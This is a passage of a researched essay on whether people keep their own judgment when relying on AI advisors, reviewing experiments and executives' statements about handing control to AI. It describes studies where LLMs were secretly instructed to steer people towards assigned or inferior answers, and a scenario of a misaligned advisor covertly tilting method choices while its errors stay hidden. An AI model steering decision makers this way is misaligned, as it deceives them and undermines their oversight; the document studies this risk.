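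Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He wrote that society should never trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for more efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. Axios told Newsweek, Castro's publisher, that it stood by its reporting. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

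Other company leaders had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch." His colleague Dean Ball told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would displace people as the driving force of society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

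Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei accusing some unnamed rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products." On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal does not name anyone to check that companies comply. Some critics did not accept Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism.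 I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer this support from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

No executive in this dispute publicly defended letting AI govern. But governing is hard to distinguish from completing tasks when an AI system only advises. Each vaccine order or clinic review is a single task, yet if the minister approves them all for years without being able to recognize a bad one, the AI system is effectively running the ministry.

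### How trust responds to bad advice

People who think that trust corrects itself can point to Yaniv and Kleinberger, who measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they were willing to pay for it in a fourth. Participants formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv and Kleinberger relate this to a general tendency to give bad information about a person more weight than good.

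This unevenness can be rational. Suppose the minister thinks the AI system is either sound and gets 1% of its forecasts wrong, or faulty and gets 20% wrong. A wrong forecast is twenty times as likely from a faulty system, so it multiplies the odds that the system is faulty by 20. A correct forecast multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81, so it takes about fourteen correct forecasts to offset one wrong one. An advisor that wanted to keep its influence would therefore have to be very careful about mistakes that people can see. Dietvorst's participants had less excuse for abandoning the model, because the forecaster they turned to made larger errors.

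Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues offer a deeper reason for optimism in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argue that people have evolved abilities to judge what others tell them, by assessing the speaker's competence and honesty and by comparing the message with what they already believe. Without these abilities, listeners would be so easy to exploit that they would do better to stop listening. In a 2011 online exchange about Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's paper, Mercier used the theory to explain egocentric discounting as a defense against people who may be trying to mislead. He also thinks that people developed argument partly to make up for the good information that discounting throws away, since a listener who can examine an advisor's reasons doesn't have to rely on trust alone.

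Yaniv doubted that distrust causes people to discount advice, because conversation seems to depend on assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate. He suggested a test in which advisors earn a bonus when the decision maker does well. If distrust causes discounting, the discounting should disappear. Mercier answered that human minds might not be prepared for such perfectly shared interests, and that people can trust most of the time because they are always vigilant.

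A small experiment in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* shows both vigilance and one of its limits. Seventeen people estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors. The experimenters described one advisor as always giving its best advice and the other as sometimes trying to steer people away from the right answer. When participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. The same procedure generated both advisors' answers, and participants got no feedback that could have revealed this, so they were responding to the advisors' reputations and not to the quality of the advice. An AI system that has served a ministry well for ten years has about as good a reputation as an advisor can have.

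Vigilance can also fail when several sources agree. In his exchange with Mercier, Yaniv cited his own earlier experiments in which people gave too little credit to independent opinions that conflicted and too much to opinions that agreed because they came from related sources. A minister whose staff and consultants all use the same AI system would see this kind of agreement.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They criticize tests of AI persuasion in which participants risk little or nothing by being persuaded, since agreeing with a chatbot at the end of an experiment is very different from giving it one's savings. But their prediction is about persuasion that people have good reason to resist, and a minister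 who follows a system with an excellent record believes she is acting in her own interest.

### Visible errors and a way to leave

People can correct misplaced trust only if they see the advisor's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the algorithms fail, either because the predictions are almost perfect or because the errors stay hidden. They presented this as hopeful, since the models in their experiments deserved more use. But it also means that an advisor whose errors stay hidden can gain the same reputation as one that makes almost none.

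Suppose the system makes 200 recommendations a year and the ministry eventually learns the right answer for 20 of them. If the system's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, the minister should expect to see two errors in the following year, with a 12% chance of seeing none, so she would usually get some warning. This assumes that errors are just as common where the ministry gets feedback as where it doesn't. If they are concentrated in decisions without feedback, such as closing a clinic, she may see none, however many there are. Logg and colleagues note that forecasts about finance, the environment and world politics often take years to check, and that an employer who hires one candidate never learns how the other would have done.

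The minister must also be able to stop relying on the system, which becomes harder as her ministry's own skills decline. Suppose its forecasters start with a typical error of 100 and the system with 50, so the best weight on the system's advice is 0.8. Years later, the system's error triples to 150, and the minister notices at once. If she has kept her forecasters in practice, the best weight falls to 0.31, and she should rely mainly on them. If she has let them go, and the remaining staff have a typical error of 200, the best weight is still 0.64. Following the system is still better than going without it, even though she knows it has become much worse. It also still passes Raz's test, because the test compares its advice with what she could manage alone. A competing advisor with independent errors could give her an alternative. So could her old forecasters, but she would have to keep paying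 them during the years when the system was better.

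## Does a run of good advice make people follow the next piece?

The pessimistic argument depends on each success making the minister readier to follow the next recommendation, and the optimistic reply depends on each failure making her less ready. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested both assumptions. Failures reduced reliance, but only if people learned the right answers. The evidence that successes increase reliance is weaker, mainly because people followed the AI so readily from the start.

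### Four experiments with an AI that argues its case

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which would be smoother, a real billiard ball or a model of the Earth reduced to the same size. In the first two experiments, people got about half of the questions right, which is no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model that Jones and colleagues had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether correct or incorrect. In the first experiment, participants knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

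The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. All four were about questions on which the participant felt sure, and the advisor agreed with the participant in two and disagreed in the other two. A participant whose advisor was always right therefore saw it support two of their correct answers and contradict two of their wrong ones. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

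| Experiment | Final question | Right answers shown? | Advisor always right before | Advisor half right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
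| 4 (140 people) | Participant sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Some people would change an answer they were unsure of even without advice. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence from 0 to 1, so someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone who was certain never would. In the first experiment, confidence on the final question averaged 21%, so about 40% of participants should have switched by chance. The always-wrong advisor persuaded 61%, even though participants had just seen it get four answers in a row wrong. In the third experiment, the chance rate was about 3%, and the 21% who followed the always-wrong advisor were too few to rule out chance.

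When participants never learned the right answers, the advisor's record made no detectable difference to whether they followed its advice. In the second experiment, all three groups followed the advice at almost identical rates. The third experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Those without feedback followed the always-wrong advisor slightly more often than the always-right one, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

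People without feedback still resisted some of the bad advice. In the second experiment, they followed the always-right advisor in 83% of disagreements during the first four conversations and the always-wrong one in 53%. Afterwards, they estimated that the always-wrong advisor had made more errors. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed it as often as the always-right one. They had rejected some advice without becoming more cautious about the next piece. A minister might likewise reject a doubtful recommendation about a clinic and trust the next one as much as before, unless somebody confirmed that she had been right to object.

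Participants' own knowledge protected them from being misled only when they were confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that people who were 50% confident were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. At 90% confidence, the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the true answer. But confidence was a poor guide to who needed correcting, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

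### Reliance that starts high

Jones and colleagues expected people to distrust the AI at first and defer to it only after it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, however, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it in a first conversation. After four correct answers, 90% switched, but chance could explain the increase. With the half-right AI, the figure fell to 55%. The researchers concluded that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained", which fits the older finding that reputations are easier to lose than to gain.

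That comparison probably understates the effect of success. The AI argued for the truth in about 80% of the first conversations used for the comparison but in only half of the final ones, and true answers are somewhat easier to defend. The fairest starting point is the first conversation of the half-right group, where the AI was as likely to argue for a false answer as for a true one. From there, people's willingness to switch rose from 74% to 90%, and chance would produce an increase this large about one time in 25. A second way of adjusting for whether the AI was arguing for the truth gave weaker evidence of an increase. In the first experiment, the always-right advisor's success also rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the increases are suggestive at best.

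The third experiment gives better evidence that successes matter. Two groups talked to an advisor that was at first always right, but only one group learned that it had been right. When the advisor then argued for a falsehood, 67% of that group followed it, against 38% of the other. Each group had roughly fifty people, so chance is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap. But the feedback taught people both that the advisor had been right four times and that they themselves had been confidently wrong twice. Both are good reasons to give the next piece of advice more weight, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

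These results also show what happens when an advisor with a perfect record gives bad advice, as in the fifth step of the pessimistic argument. In the first experiment, an advisor that had always been right argued for a false answer to a question participants were unsure about. It persuaded 23 of 24 participants (96%), though with so few people the true rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. The advisor that had been right half the time persuaded 71% of 21 people in the same situation. The third experiment was larger, and persuasion was harder because participants had the right answer and were on average 95% confident in it. Two-thirds of those who had seen the advisor proved right four times still gave up their answer.

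Such rates seem hard to reconcile with the average weight of 0.39 in earlier experiments on advice. The difference is partly because the AI argued for its answers. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" stating the correct answer without reasons. Only 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This fits Yaniv's explanation of egocentric discounting, since the message gave people no reasons to weigh against their own. People discount an unexplained answer from an AI, as they do a stranger's estimate, but an AI that explains itself can overcome much of this resistance.

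A good record also made people more likely to follow bare answers. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. People can learn that an advisor's answers are worth following without building a relationship with it over several conversations.

### AI advisors and human advisors

In the fourth experiment, some people got advice from OpenAI's GPT-5 and others from another participant. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human's 65% of the time. The gap was already large in first conversations that began with a disagreement, where people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human's 50% of the time. Participants weren't told which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those with the AI recognized that it was an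 AI.

A good record also increased the AI's influence more than it did that of human advisors. In the final conversation, the always-right AI persuaded 90% of people and the half-right AI persuaded 55%. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The half-right AI persuaded 74% of people in its first conversations. If that is taken as the starting point, about half of the AI's 35-point gap came from influence gained after successes and half from influence lost after errors.

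The human advisors were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the computer assigned them, even if they thought it was wrong. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who gives an explanation like that may get little credit for being right. Participants thought always-right humans and always-right AIs made about equally few errors, but they rated the AI as more reliable, at 5.4 out of 7 against 4.3. The experiment shows that an AI can beat a stranger who knows little about the subject, but a minister's longtime adviser, who knows the subject and has a record of their own, would be a much stronger competitor.

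### Longer runs of advice

Other experiments followed people for more than five rounds. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. A chat partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and a wrong answer on the others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 46% for Claude and 35% for humans.

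Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, while the humans' influence did not. Claude was misleading people on about half the questions, and Liu and colleagues link the decline to people seeing that it was unreliable. The AI in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which was right about half the time, lost influence in the same way. Neither result suggests that people would follow an AI less over time if it were nearly always right, although Claude's decline is sometimes taken as a sign that people grow wiser about AI with use. The other experiments can be criticized for offering no money for correct answers, but people in the quiz lost money when they were misled and still followed the AI to a wrong answer nearly half the time.

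An advisor that mostly helps seems to gain influence over a longer run. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarizes six studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness with an AI's help. Over 30 rounds, participants made an estimate, saw the AI's and decided whether to change their own. They also got feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. At first, many treated the AI as a second opinion and changed their ratings only slightly. Across three sessions they came to rely on it more, and their accuracy improved. Most people still ended up between their own estimate and the AI's. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants.

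Reliance rose in the credit studies, probably because it started low. The participants were adjusting numbers, a task in which people usually discount advice, and they had plenty of room to move closer to the AI. People who already accept an AI's answer in 83% of disagreements have much less room to increase their reliance.

The credit raters' first estimates also moved closer to the AI's, which the weight of advice does not reflect. In the earlier vaccine example, the minister's first estimate was 100,000 doses, the system recommended 160,000 and she ordered 124,000, a weight of 0.4. Suppose she faces the same question a year later, and experience with the system has raised her first estimate to 140,000. If she then orders 148,000, the weight is still 0.4, although her order is much closer to the recommendation. A researcher who looked only at the weight would conclude that the system's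 influence had not grown. In the credit studies, accuracy also rose, so the change was at least partly for the better. People may have learned more about credit or learned to predict what the AI would recommend.

When participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year, they were much more likely to follow the AI if its number was close to that score, and they relied on their own judgment if the two conflicted. Last year's score is separate information, so its agreement with the AI was some evidence that the AI was right, unlike agreement among reports that all come from the same AI system.

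### Why one more success changes so little

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) looked at what people believe about an AI after each success or failure. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people completed 30 trials each, divided among grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On every trial, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct and estimated how likely the AI was to be correct in the future.

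In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change. It was more likely to change when the feedback was further from what the person had expected. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged number doesn't prove that the person learned nothing, because people round their answers or don't bother to report a small change. Still, the pattern suggests that when people already expect an advisor to be right, its successes will usually change their reported estimates little.

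The researchers compared people's estimates with those of an ideal learner. Suppose someone begins by expecting the AI to be right with probability p, and holds that opinion as firmly as if it rested on S earlier cases. After c correct answers and f failures, the ideal estimate is

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose a minister starts with an estimate of 80% and an S of 10, a value Biswas and colleagues used for many participants. One success raises her estimate to 9/11, or 82%, while one failure lowers it to 8/11, or 73%. The failure has four times the effect because it is further from what she expected. On average, people in the experiment adjusted their estimates about half as much as the formula implies (a slope of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among the estimates that changed, the slope was 0.95. Because this figure excludes the estimates that didn't change, it can't show that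 people are nearly ideal learners. But it suggests that the overall average is low because many estimates didn't change at all, while a smaller number changed by roughly the right amount.

The formula also helps explain why Jones and colleagues found so little increase in reliance. Four successes would raise the minister's estimate only from 80% to 86%, a change that a small experiment could easily miss. After 100 successes, though, it would be 98%. A failure would then lower it by less than one percentage point, compared with seven at the start, so an error that would have made her wary early on would hardly affect her trust.

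This is reasonable only if the advisor's accuracy stays the same. Developers update AI systems often, so some of a hundred successes may have come from an earlier version, and a minister who knows this should give recent errors more weight than the formula does. If she doesn't, her long experience will make her slow to notice that the system has changed.

### Advice from a source people dislike

Some people dislike AI whatever its record. In experiments on investment decisions, Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, found that people who disliked AI were still influenced by its advice. The experiments had 1,250 participants, according to Antipov (2026) in *Ненавидите нейросети?*. pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* describes the result as a negative attitude combined with conscious dependence. Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному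 интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые* attributes the result to people giving more weight, when they make a decision, to how useful the advice seems than to their dislike of its source.

Earlier work from the same university is consistent with these findings. *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) describes two studies, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 people over 26. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports that 716 people made similar use of advice from AI and from humans. Some of these participants may also have been in the 2026 experiments, so the results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

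People's stated preferences also differed from the advice they followed in other financial experiments. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Most people chose the professional when given a choice, but people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more. Seeing how the investments were performing along the way reduced this difference.

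Telling people that an advisor has an interest in their choice may not reduce its influence either. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

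Trust and reliance also diverged in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. When asked how likely they would be to follow the always-wrong advisor in a real situation, participants gave it 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had just followed its advice. They thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. Because people may follow advice from a source they say they distrust, a survey showing widespread distrust of AI among officials would be weak evidence of how much AI influenced their decisions.

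### From five conversations to years of use

The experiments by Jones and colleagues show that people may rely heavily on a new AI advisor in the first days, before it has earned their trust, and that early errors reduce this reliance if people find out about them. Much of the second step in the pessimistic argument is therefore unnecessary, since an advisor that starts with 83% agreement needs a good record mainly to avoid losing it. The experiments also support the optimistic view, but only for decisions whose results become known.

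Five short conversations are much weaker evidence of what happens after a thousand. If a minister's acceptance rate rose from 90% to 99%, the minister would reject one recommendation in a hundred instead of one in ten. Whether reliance rises that far depends on things a single session leaves out, such as habit, deadlines and what colleagues do. Some differences from the laboratory should make a minister more careful, such as having days to think, being able to ask other people and having to answer for the result. The AI in the experiments also contradicted every participant in the final conversation, whereas a minister who asks for advice before forming an opinion has no view for it to contradict.

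A better study would last most of a year and involve people who make the same kind of decision every day, such as buyers who order stock for pharmacies, using an AI system that was right about 99% of the time. Half would learn how every order turned out, and the other half would learn the results of only a few. In the final week, the researchers would add newcomers to both groups, with the same job experience but no history with the system. Everyone would then receive one plausible but badly wrong recommendation, and a second team would stop any resulting order before it reached a supplier. Each person could receive only one such recommendation, because discovering the error would spoil the system's record of reliability.

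If the long-term users accepted the bad recommendation more often than the newcomers did, especially if they had seen the system proved right, the good record would be the likely cause. If both groups accepted it equally often, a year of success would have added little to their initial trust. The researchers should also log whether each buyer opened the sales figures before approving the order, since people who check bad advice and still accept it need different help from people who never check. The study would need about 150 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 75%. A large pharmacy chain employs that many buyers and would have its own reasons to want the answer.

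## Do decision makers keep a judgment of their own?

The pessimistic argument also assumes that people's own judgment weakens as they use an AI advisor, or never forms. Reliance rates can't be used to test this assumption, because someone who thought hard and agreed with the advisor looks the same in the data as someone who followed its advice without thinking.

### A trial in which both options were defensible

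*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial of expert decisions that have no single right answer. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences, each spent about an hour analyzing data with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, the company behind the trial. Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40% of its members had signed up for. The board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not said what it meant by productivity.

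The analysts had to make four choices about method and then a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options the researchers considered defensible for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining (difference-in-differences) | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
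| Which farms to cover | Those that had enrolled | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production, so that large farms count for more |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that each choice of method could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. Because the threshold was 3 to 4%, these choices could decide the fate of the service.

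For each analyst and each decision, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor and gave the agent that choice in instructions the analyst couldn't see. In the same instructions, they told the agent to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side.

On the four choices of method, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent leaned towards it than when it leaned the other way. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the recommendation depended on the earlier choices. Using only the agent's leans on those four choices, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing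 the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent a side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

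The agent gave its reasons openly and the analysts could read them, so Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, goes too far in comparing this to subliminal manipulation. The 15% figure is also weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because people who find an argument convincing usually repeat it when asked for their reasons, without saying where they heard it. The omission matters more to the board of the cooperative, which receives a report with an expert's name on it and can't tell that a different coin toss might have reversed the advice.

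### Influence that leaves no error to find

The analysts' behavior can't be called overreliance, because neither option was better. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that most research on AI advice can identify overreliance only when there is a right answer. A reviewer has the same difficulty. If they reran an analyst's code, they would get the same numbers, and if they examined the choice of method, they would find a respectable one.

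A misaligned advisor could use this to steer a decision without making a mistake. Suppose the health ministry pays for a mobile clinic and will keep it only if it cuts hospital admissions by at least 4%. The ministry's analyst faces four choices of method. The middle estimate is 3.5%, and each choice moves it up or down by one point, so there are sixteen reasonable ways to do the analysis, with results from −0.5% to 7.5%. Only five of them put the cut above 4%, so an analyst who chose at random would save the clinic 31% of the time. Now suppose the AI system has some reason to favor keeping the clinic. It argues for the option that gives the higher estimate at each choice, and the analyst agrees 86% of the time. At least three of the four choices then raise the estimate in 90% of cases, which is enough to save the clinic. The trial didn't test a coordinated push like this, because the researchers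 drew each lean separately and the leans often moved the estimate in opposite directions.

An AI system can have this sort of influence without a hidden aim. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten health ministries asked the same system to evaluate their mobile clinics, they would probably get ten analyses built on the same choices, and their agreement would look like a consensus among experts. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers warn of such a false consensus and say it could also weaken independent reviews of AI safety.

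The analysts who used the agent also seem to have done better work. IT之家 reports serious flaws of method or coding in 6% of their analyses, compared with 55% of those by eleven other recruits who chose to work without AI. The eleven also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. The comparison isn't fair, since the recruits chose whether to use AI, and 55% of eleven is only six people. But it shows how a ministry's error rate could fall while the AI system took over more and more of its choices, so that an official who counted mistakes would conclude that the arrangement was working well.

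On some of the choices, the analysts could reasonably take the agent's suggestion, because when two methods are equally sound, doing so is as good as tossing a coin and saves time. Other choices depend on what the cooperative wants. The members and their board should decide whether a large farm counts for more than a small one, and whether members who never enrolled matter to the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that such decisions come down to the experience and values of whoever makes them, but in the trial the values came from a random draw.

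Herdağdelen and colleagues list several limitations. They told the agent to argue for one side and used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a sample of fifty could easily miss a moderate effect.

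Unfamiliarity with farming may be the most important of these limits. A minister who has argued about rural clinics for ten years has views that an analyst who first encountered the cooperative that morning would not have. Still, some analysts took a side before the agent gave its view. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

### Persuasion, saved effort and lost ability

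Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or simply went along. Studies of AI advice often don't separate these explanations, and sometimes also mix them with a more lasting loss of the ability to judge. The minister may drop her own view of a clinic because the system's argument convinces her. She may agree because she doesn't have the afternoon it would take to work out a view. Or she may have left such questions to the system for so long that she could no longer work out a view even if she had the time.

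Different tests would show why a decision maker adopted the AI advisor's view. If its argument convinced her, she should still hold and defend that view a month later, with the system switched off. If she was saving effort, she should judge noticeably better as soon as somebody gives her more time or a stronger reason to care. If she has lost the ability to judge for herself, neither will help until she has practiced again.

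The trial shows signs both that the agent persuaded analysts and that analysts went along with it to save effort. Analysts who changed sides after the agent disagreed had at least heard an argument against their view. But KIberblick reports that for 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and that for 77%, the agent stated its preference before the analysts stated theirs. Many probably had no opinion yet for the agent to change. Analysts later used the agent's arguments, but this doesn't show that they were persuaded, because someone who went along without thinking would also need reasons to give on a questionnaire. A session of about an hour is too short to show any loss of ability.

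Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues that gives clearer evidence of persuasion, because it recorded people's preferences before and after they talked to the AI. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four possible answers, one designed to be the best. Some participants consulted a neutral advisor. Others had an advisor whose hidden instructions awarded it 100 points for moving the user to a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third advisor had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

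The advisors with hidden aims multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by about five to eight. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of the people these advisors had steered still called them helpful. The influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect, so it seems to come from ordinary advice with a different purpose. Some participants mentioned, unprompted, that the advisor might have its own motive. The problems were hypothetical, however, so participants risked less by stating a preference for a bad fitness tracker than they would have by buying one.

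### Giving up "I don't know"

A minister who admits that she doesn't know what effect closing a clinic would have can commission a survey or postpone the decision. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. They could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted to rule out that people were sensibly deferring to a good source, so they chose details that people rarely describe online, to make the language model invent its answers. The model was almost always wrong. Because the questions were chosen this way, the results don't show how accurate AI usually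 is.

In the first two experiments, half the participants could ask the AI about each question. The next two also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not participants wanted it.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI |
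|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". The share of questions they answered correctly also fell, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments. Using the AI's wrong answers only to fill gaps would not have lowered that share, so some people must have dropped answers they knew, or could have worked out, in favor of ones the AI had made up.

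People with the AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, which asked about confidence, their average without payment was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people on their own. With payment, the averages were 74 and 38. This helps explain why payment did so little to bring back "I don't know". With ten cents to win and ten to lose, answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. People with the AI were on average about 74% sure, and someone that sure should answer, but only 17% of their answers were right.

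Payment improved accuracy for people with the AI. They asked for its advice a little less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the second experiment. In the last experiment, where nobody could avoid the advice, they gave twice as many right answers when they were paid for accuracy. This suggests that they deferred at least partly to save effort. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to. But in the last two experiments, payment closed only about a third of the gap in right answers between people with the AI and people without it. Ten cents is very little money, so a larger sum might have closed more of the gap. Some people may also have believed the AI and so had no reason to try harder.

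Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. If they do, most of their decisions will improve, because they will usually get a good answer where they would have had none. The harm would come with questions that neither the person nor the system can answer. For example, a ministry considering closing a village's clinic may hear a fluent forecast of the effects and never order the survey needed to find out.

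### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and one's own reasoning. They contrast this with using a tool to support one's reasoning, such as working out which sum to do and leaving the arithmetic to a calculator.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but a quick check shows that it costs five. Such puzzles are useful here because anyone who scrutinizes the tempting answer has a good chance of noticing that it is wrong.

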